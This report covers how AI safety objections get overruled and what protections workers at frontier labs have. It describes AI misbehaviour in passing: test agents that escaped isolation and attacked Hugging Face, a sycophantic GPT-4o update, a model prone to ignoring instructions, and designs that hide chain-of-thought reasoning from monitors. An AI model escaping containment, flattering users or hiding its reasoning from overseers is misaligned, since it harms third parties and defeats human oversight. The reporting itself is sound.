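# Whistleblower protection, refusal of work and unions for AI company employees

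## How a safety objection can be overruled, and what a worker can do about it

Employees of artificial intelligence companies sometimes conclude that their employer is about to release something dangerous, break a law, or take on work they think is wrong. Whistleblower protection, the right to refuse work and trade unions all affect what such an employee can do next and what consequences she may face. This matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. These companies do much of the safety testing of their own models, so their staff tend to learn of a danger before a regulator or the public does. This is especially true of the safety teams, who test models for dangers, research how to control the models, or advise the company on whether to release them.

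A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at her employer to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. Retaliation is any harm the employer does her in return, from a lost bonus to dismissal. Many countries forbid some forms of retaliation, but legislators wrote most of those laws with fraud, pollution or unsafe workplaces in mind. The laws are an awkward fit for a half-tested AI model, partly because of how a company decides to release one.

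### Who decides on a release

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their procedures, so outsiders can see how the decision is supposed to be made. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests on a new model, such as tests of how much it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. They write one report on the results and another on the planned safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

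The group can advise against a launch but cannot veto it. The chief executive may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and may decide without hearing the group at all; the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Company leadership appoints the chair, and appoints the members for one-year terms. OpenAI undertakes to document the group's reasoning and to give employees a summary of its recommendation on request. This gives the advice some force, because an executive who launches against a written recommendation knows that colleagues can find out.

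The board has the closest thing to a veto. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the board's Safety and Security Committee as having authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, and under the framework the board may reverse the chief executive's decision. But the committee can act only on problems it knows about, and under the framework it gets its reports from the same executives who made the decision. An engineer's objection can be rejected several levels below the committee and never reach it.

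Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After deciding, they send the decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board. A worker's written objection should therefore reach people above the chief executive, but only after the decision has been made. The board and the trust must approve in advance only where the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. The Responsible Scaling Officer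 seems closer to holding a veto than OpenAI's advisory group does, since the decision belongs to two people, but the procedure has no rule for what happens when they disagree.

OpenAI also has outsiders test its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it signed agreements in November 2026 that give the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, source code and the engineers responsible. The evaluators will publish their findings, which are again a form of advice. Management also decides how many testers the company employs. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

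### What presses on the decision

A company usually fixes a launch date before the last test is finished. A late test then obviously delays the launch, while the harm it might uncover is only a possibility. OpenAI's framework also slightly favors keeping to the schedule, since the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Investment adds to the pressure to launch. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors on that scale expect products and revenue.

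Both companies' rules take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's reasoning for this kind of clause is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious and hard for a worker to answer, because her manager can accept everything she says about the model and still conclude that launching it is safer than falling behind.

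How often the pressure to launch overrides safety objections is disputed. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents under test at the company broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that claim. OpenAI replied, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. Two days after the filing, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal training, held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra and adopted requirements that slow its releases. Safety concerns therefore do sometimes delay launches. However, these delays came after the attack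 had become public, so they reveal little about what happens to an objection that nobody outside the company has heard.

When OpenAI's directors make safety and security decisions, they are also legally required to consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won this concession when OpenAI restructured, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers it the most important one they won. An engineer can appeal to the directors' duty, but she would have trouble enforcing it.

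### Five options

A worker whose manager has overruled her can, broadly, do one of five things, or several in turn.

- She can object inside the company, to a more senior manager, through an internal reporting channel or to the board.
- She can report to an authority, such as a regulator or an attorney general.
- She can speak to the public, through a journalist or under her own name.
- She can refuse the task, for example by declining to sign a release document or to run a training job.
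- She can resign, with or without giving her reasons.

A worker can object, speak out, refuse work, report to an authority or resign on her own. The first three also have well-known collective forms: the petition, the open letter and the strike. Colleagues can report to an authority together, but most reports are individual because they depend on what one person saw and the law protects the person who made the disclosure. Resignation is also individual, although a whole research team that credibly threatens to leave has a strong bargaining position. Collective action takes time to organise, so it suits a dispute over a policy or contract that will run for months better than one over a launch due in a few days.

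Resigning has a downside for everyone else, because the worker can no longer see the test results and the company has one fewer person to object the next time.

### What holds a worker back

American employment is at-will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or without giving a reason. An engineer who loses her job after objecting therefore has to find a law that forbids her dismissal. She then usually has to fight over whether her objection caused it, because the company will tend to blame a reorganisation or a weak performance review. Every option except resignation carries this risk of dismissal. The risk is greatest for refusing work, because the refusal is visible and a manager can describe it as not doing the job. Britain has no at-will default. After a qualifying period, an employee there can challenge a dismissal as unfair, and the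 employer must show a fair reason for it.

Confidentiality restricts speaking to the public more than other ways of raising an objection. Frontier developers ordinarily have their staff sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing confidential information, and the test results of an unreleased model are among the most confidential information a company has. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Either can still bind a worker after she resigns. They are weaker obstacles to reporting to an authority, because many whistleblower laws override contract terms that would block such a report.

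Much of the pay at a private AI company is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Shares vest, or become the worker's own, in stages over several years. If a hypothetical grant of $2 million vests evenly over four years, an engineer who resigns or is dismissed after eighteen months keeps $750,000 and forfeits $1.25 million. Resigning therefore means losing unvested equity, and any other action puts it at risk to the extent that it might lead to dismissal. Even vested equity can be hard to sell, because no stock exchange trades a private company's shares. A former employee can often sell only in sales that the company organises and on terms it sets, which may give the company a hold over her long after she has left.

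A foreign worker's right to live in the country may also depend on the job. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after her employment ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. A sponsored worker in Britain faces a similarly short deadline. Sponsored workers therefore risk more than citizens do by resigning on principle, and dismissal is a much larger threat to them.

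Acting together reduces some of these risks for workers. A company that would readily dismiss one engineer will hesitate to dismiss two hundred in the week of a launch. But acting as a group doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement, and a colleague on a visa still risks more than the others by signing the same petition.

### Breach of law, lawful danger and moral objection

The legal definition of a whistleblower is much narrower than the one used in public debate, which tends to include every dissenting AI worker. A worker's legal position depends first on what she is objecting to.

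Most protection covers reports of a breach of law, such as a developer telling a regulator that it completed a test it never ran. The worker usually needs only a reasonable belief that the breach occurred, not proof, so she can still be protected if she makes an honest mistake.

Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. A researcher may accept that the company ran every test it promised but think they were the wrong tests. Since OpenAI's chief executive is allowed to accept residual risk, a launch that the researcher considers reckless can fully comply with the company's procedure. Some laws protect reports of danger even when no law is broken, but they set conditions, and much of the difficulty for AI workers comes from those conditions.

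An employee may not be able to tell whether a danger is also a breach of law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the testing environment. An engineer who had noticed those signs would have known of a danger. The court still has to decide whether there was also a breach of law, because the state's case rests on broad provisions against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

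Company promises make it even harder to tell whether skipping a safety step breaks the law. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) promises to test models before deployment, with priority for biological capabilities. Skipping a test may be illegal if a law holds the developer to such a document, but otherwise it only breaks a promise. The developer can also amend the document. OpenAI presents material changes to a board committee and allows itself 30 days after a change to publish it with the reasons, so a worker could in principle report the breach of a commitment that the company had already withdrawn.

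A worker may also object to a lawful project on moral grounds. An engineer assigned to adapt a model for a military contract, for example, may dispute none of the facts, and a regulator would find nothing to investigate. She wants the company to excuse her from the work or to drop it, and whistleblower law rarely helps with either. She needs a right to refuse, meaning a legal or contractual right to decline a task on grounds of law, safety or conscience without punishment, or else enough colleagues who share her objection.

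### The skipped-test example

A hypothetical case involves most of these difficulties. An engineer works at a private AI lab in San Francisco with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In its published safety framework, the lab promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone make biological weapons. She finds that the next model will launch before that test is finished. She objects, but her manager overrules her. She could report the matter, tell a journalist, or refuse to sign off on the release. A colleague in London faces the same situation under UK law.

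## Cases in which safety staff say they were overruled

Several real disputes at AI companies partly resemble the skipped-test example, and the strength of the evidence for them varies a lot. A company's admission that it overrode its own testers is strong evidence, because the company gains nothing by inventing it. Sworn testimony is somewhat weaker, although a witness risks prosecution for lying and faces cross-examination. A named employee who speaks publicly risks her reputation but usually saw only her own part of the company. Readers can't judge an anonymous source's motives, though several sources who agree are stronger evidence than one. The hardest cases to assess are dismissals where the worker and the company give incompatible reasons and neither has published the documents that would settle the matter.

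This ranking orders the cases by how confident one can be that they happened, not by how dangerous they were. The best-documented case, for example, concerns a chatbot that flattered people.

### OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explained how this had happened.

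Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small number of users. In-house experts had also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the users in the trial liked the update, but some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

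OpenAI chose to launch the update, which users liked, despite what it described as the testers' "subjective flags". It didn't name the people who made that choice, but it conceded that this "was the wrong call". The problem was clear by the Sunday after the launch. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

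The user trial was a poor check for flattery. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. The trial measured much the same preference. A model that flatters people would tend to do well on both, so the testers' vague unease was better evidence than it seemed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to overrule the testers because of the metrics.

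The case is a limited example of overruled safety staff because the testers were experienced model designers, not members of a safety team, and they didn't predict the harm that followed. Staff also gave different explanations of what went wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one model designer who blamed the instructions the update launched with, and the head of model behaviour, who said the company had used feedback too crudely. OpenAI's account still shows that people whose job was to notice problems found one, and that the company launched the update anyway because of favourable numbers.

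OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user metrics look good. It had previously used its tests for some of these problems more to track progress than to block releases. The new rule gives testers' judgement more formal weight, but someone still has to decide how heavily to weigh a feeling that something is off against a launch date.

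### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk claimed that the company had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose to become a business. Several former insiders testified about how OpenAI handled safety reviews, although the trial wasn't about whether any particular model was safe.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, said that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board, the joint panel responsible for reviewing such releases, had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the process once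 models became more powerful. In this case a business partner bypassed the safety process, rather than a manager hearing an objection and rejecting it. An OpenAI employee who found out in time would have had to stop another company's release.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). If Murati is right, Altman tried to remove a safety step by misreporting legal advice. A worker who heard the same claim from her manager would have had no easy way to check it.

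Murati's answer, though, concerns what Altman told her and doesn't establish that the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion about a hypothetical doesn't add to the evidence that the review didn't happen.

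Former board member Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Natasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman as a director in November 2023 and resigned after his return, testified that directors had doubted whether they could trust what he told them.

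Most of these witnesses had some reason to favour Musk or to criticise OpenAI. Musk owns a competing AI developer, Zilis works for another of his companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Murati now runs her own AI company. But Murati's evidence is hard to dismiss as a grudge, because she also testified that in 2023 she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, fearing that the company would fall apart. Altman rejected the accusation that he and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he argued that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure.

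A New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 revealed less about particular decisions. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, three of the companies only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to the council's speaker in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before. These former employees had worked on the technology, and their informed opinions are relevant to how much pressure staff feel, but their criticism was mostly of the race between companies. In Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, none of them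 identified a release that a particular person had opposed and a particular manager had approved.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

A safety team can also lose an argument over resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The research involves training and running large models on scarce specialised chips, so a team without chips can't test many of its ideas.

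Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike posted his reasons on 17 May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was folding the team into its other research, according to Fortune (2024). Palazzolo summarised a broader complaint in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, that management had given the team too few resources and too little say over the company's work.

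Leike is a strong source for the shortage because he ran the team and complained under his own name. The claim that OpenAI broke its 20% promise rests on anonymous sources. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that share. It drew instead on the ordinary computing budget, which management reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more capacity between these reviews, but leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that other executives, including Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's request for comment.

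Murati, the executive who later testified that Altman had misled her about a safety review, reportedly helped to turn down a safety team's requests for chips. This makes it harder to divide the company into people who cared about safety and people who didn't.

The promise was also vague enough to be hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly everything in the final year. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first ten months and still kept its promise. That is harder to argue after OpenAI disbanded the team, which could then never receive the rest, although OpenAI might have counted safety research elsewhere in the company towards the total. Anyone trying to report a broken commitment would have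 the same difficulty showing what the company had committed to.

The sources disagreed about why the team was short of chips. Five said that access worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss him, and stopped taking part in the team's work after Altman returned. These sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over the budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean the company never gave the work the priority it had announced.

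OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. This was a real disagreement about research, and a reasonable executive could prefer to spend scarce chips on testing systems that people were about to use. But in the passages Kahn quoted, neither of them disputed Leike's claim about computing power. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was reassigning them.

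Campbell testified in 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra, that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and Superalignment. Journalists reported Superalignment's end in May 2024, the week it happened, so their reports are a better guide to the date than her later recollection. Campbell left because she didn't see another job at the company in which she could do the work she wanted.

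### Compressed tests, a research paper and an image generator

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is probably the closest reported case to an unfinished test. In July, The Washington Post, citing anonymous employees, reported that the company had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a fixed launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because a company can complete every planned test in a week and still leave testers little time to follow up an odd result. An engineer who objected to such a schedule could have reported only that the testing was rushed.

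Two earlier cases at Google began with research instead of a launch. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's AI ethics team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, and Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Google's research leadership said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of its standard for publication. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared the following month.

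Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who wasn't on a safety team, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, and found that it would produce violent and sexualised pictures from harmless requests. He reported this internally from December 2023 and urged Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Microsoft kept it available and referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board, and he published the letters. Microsoft said that it had proper internal channels for such concerns, and within days of the letters' publication it blocked some of the requests he had complained about. The publicity apparently achieved more than his months of internal reports, although one engineer's experience can't show how Microsoft treats such reports in general.

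### Dismissals with two explanations

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, citing a breach of trust over sensitive information. Balesni wrote publicly that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak and Balesni had been trying to influence two decisions. One concerned the "chain of thought" that many current models write as they work on a problem. Staff can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's investigators used it to work out how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Some newer designs would let models reason at greater length while writing less down. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni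 and others drafted a proposal in August that companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

The other decision was how much access to give METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face attack. Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. The company settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak one of METR's contacts. Korbak lost part of the argument, but METR still published a detailed report.

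On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the site's source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had also worked on METR's inquiry. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information. About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

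OpenAI said that the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, it added that its investigation had confirmed the violations. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's public reply to the researchers, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gave no more detail about what they had done.

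Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the leak and said the article had damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. They wrote that Korbak's job required him to communicate closely with METR while the company was still working out its rules for such an investigation. Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

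Wang said that OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman then said that the company had no problem with the access, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

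The public evidence doesn't settle which side is right. In OpenAI's favour, all three had been posting about the dangers of AI for weeks without losing their jobs. In September Korbak wrote that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and that their managers had known about and accepted their conduct. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may find a genuine breach of procedure and punish it more severely because the employee has been troublesome. To test for that, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal with outside researchers, and the company hasn't published this.

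At the New York hearing four days later, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said she hadn't been involved in the decision and didn't know whether it concerned information sharing. She pointed to the company's policies against retaliation.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to shut out independent evaluators. On paper, that hasn't happened, since OpenAI signed access agreements with four organisations in November, including METR. They also worried about their former colleagues at OpenAI, who Korbak said had become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but a sudden dismissal under unclear rules could have that effect even if OpenAI had a good reason for it.

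Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI followed a similar pattern. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a policy executive who opposed a planned feature for adult content in ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her because a colleague had accused her of discrimination, which she denied, and that the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. In each of these cases the objection came before the dismissal, but that doesn't prove it was the cause. People who object a lot may be more visible when a company looks for someone who broke a rule.

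### Releases that OpenAI stopped

By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, giving up a scheduled commercial release. The Standard reported that the company had found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. This is a more impressive example of caution than the withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI acted before the public had the model.

The decision may still have been easier than most. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so commercial staff had their own reasons to hold it back. OpenAI also had a substitute ready. At its developer conference it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a different model, at one-fifth of Astra's price. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. The decision would be harder for a model that customers would love, that competitors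 were about to match, and that worried only a few specialists. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, which came closer to that description.

The Astra decision also differs from the other cases in that The Standard's report mentions no argument among the staff. It gives the model's behaviour as the reason for the decision. The test results may have been so clear that nobody needed to argue, or an engineer may have spent weeks persuading her managers to take them seriously and had no reason to tell a journalist afterwards.

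### How objections become public

The cases that outsiders can see are not a fair sample of the objections that staff raise, because failed objections are much more likely to become public than successful ones. A worker who persuades her manager to delay a launch has nothing to complain about, and the company may not want to publicize the model's problem. If she fails, she may resign, talk to a reporter or testify in a lawsuit.

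An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose staff at a company raise 100 serious objections in a year and management accepts 90. If one in five of the rejected objections becomes public, but only one in 90 of the accepted ones, outsiders hear of two objections that management overruled and one that it accepted. They might conclude that the company overrules its safety staff two times out of three, when it does so one time in ten.

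Confidentiality distorts the picture in the opposite direction. If stricter contracts and a few frightening dismissals reduced the share of rejected objections that became public from two in ten to one in ten, the company would appear to have improved although its decisions were the same. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI at the time threatened in its exit agreements to take from departing staff who criticised the company. Others in the same position presumably said nothing. Nobody knows how many objections either effect hides, so the true rate cannot be calculated.

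The failed objections that become public are also unusual. The GPT-4o testers' doubts came out because the update went wrong within days for a very large number of users. If the testers had felt the same unease about an update that caused no trouble, OpenAI would have had no reason to write about it. Outsiders therefore mostly learn of the warnings that came true, and testers' instincts may look more reliable than they are. Murati's and Campbell's accounts emerged because one of the richest people in the world sued OpenAI and could compel evidence. Leike was prominent enough for a few posts to make the news, but an engineer three levels below him who lost a similar argument would probably have attracted little attention.

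The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI treats its safety staff worse than its competitors do. A boardroom crisis, a major trial and several waves of departures each brought its internal disputes into the open, and it has published more about its own mistakes than it had to. Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, yet none of the cases here comes from xAI. Its successor, SpaceXAI, was also the only company that stayed away from the New York hearing, even after the city issued a subpoena. A company with no known disputes may have an excellent safety culture, very few safety staff, or staff who are too frightened to talk.

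The cases therefore show that safety staff are sometimes overruled, and in one instance the company has admitted it. Overruling often takes a less dramatic form than a manager rejecting a warning, such as a budget committee refusing a request for chips, a business partner launching early, or a company giving good user ratings more weight than a tester's doubts. The cases can't show whether this happens to one serious objection in ten or to most of them. They also can't show how often management was right to go ahead, because people rarely investigate a launch that worried someone and then went well.

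Estimating how often safety staff are overruled would require a count of all objections, including successful ones, which only the companies could supply. OpenAI and Anthropic already put some internal advice and criticism in writing. Either could publish how many written objections it received in a year and how many changed a release, without revealing anything about its models. These figures would still omit objections that workers were too afraid to write down.

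## Arguments for and against giving AI workers a say

Giving workers a say can mean anything from promising to read their objections to letting them veto a release. Between these, a company might require a senior manager to answer each written objection, or let workers take their objections to the board or a regulator. The arguments for giving workers a say support these intermediate measures much better than they support a veto, and the arguments against it are mostly objections to a veto.

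### The case for a say

An engineer who tests a model learns the results as part of her job, but a regulator has to know enough to ask for them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%. The economists explained this partly by the fact that employees come across fraud in the course of their work, with almost no extra effort. The gap in knowledge between employees and outsiders is probably wider at an AI lab, because anyone can read a listed company's accounts but hardly anyone outside the lab can examine a model before its release.

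In many industries an inspector makes up for this by checking a factory against a fixed limit, such as the permitted concentration of a chemical. Frontier AI has few such limits. Developers largely write their own safety frameworks. In mid-September 2026 Congress was still considering the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* An inspector could check whether a lab had run the tests it promised, but deciding whether those were the right tests takes judgement, and the people best placed to judge often work for the lab.

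Their employer also has a reason to undervalue harm to outsiders. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a lab $50 million, and launching without the last test carries a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the cost of waiting. But if the lab expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $20 million, and launching looks cheaper than waiting. The engineer's equity gives her a small share in the same incentive, so her objection is more believable because it goes against her financial interest.

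Experienced researchers are scarce. A lab that loses one may need months to find a replacement, and the departing researcher may take her knowledge to a competitor. Because labs want to keep these researchers, they can influence a launch before it happens, when a regulator may not know about it.

AI workers' bargaining power could get them a say, but they might not use it for safety. A researcher who wants a reckless launch has as much bargaining power as one who wants to delay it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him.

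### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this bargaining power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes someone put off leaving and keep arguing.

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways remained bad even though lorries competed with them. He concluded that the lorries had made it easy for the most demanding customers to leave. The railway lost the people most likely to complain, and because the state supported it, it could manage without their money.

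AI labs can lose their critics in the same way. A safety researcher who is unhappy at one lab can often get a job at another, and those who care most about safety have the most reason to leave. But their new employer may become more careful, so the overall effect depends partly on which lab is building the more dangerous models.

Being able to leave easily can also give employees more influence. A manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who could start elsewhere next month than to one who has nowhere to go. But a threat to leave works only if management hears it before making the decision and believes that she would stay if it changed course. Once she has resigned, she has nothing left to bargain with. Unvested equity and visa rules keep dissenters inside the company but make their threats to leave less credible.

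Hirschman also noticed that some organisations produce harms that nobody can escape by leaving. A passenger can escape a bad railway by taking the bus, but a researcher who thinks her lab might cause a catastrophe is no safer after she resigns, and she may fear that the lab will become more reckless without her. That can be a good reason to stay and argue, but it can also become an excuse for staying quietly for years, because her presence seems more important as the company gets worse.

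### Objections and replies

Employees of AI companies are unelected, and a small number of well-paid specialists have no special right to decide how much risk the public should run. Their politics and their enthusiasm for the technology may also be unusual. This is a good argument against giving staff a veto but a poor one against letting them speak, since the executives who would otherwise decide are also unelected and usually have more money at stake. An engineer who reports a skipped test to California's attorney general is also passing the matter to an official whom voters can remove.

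A tester may also lack relevant information. The engineer in the skipped-test example might not know that an outside evaluator had completed an equivalent test the week before. If so, her manager could tell her. A company that required managers to answer objections with reasons would clear up many honest mistakes before they became disputes. Managers can lack information too, especially when their subordinates have learned not to bring them bad news.

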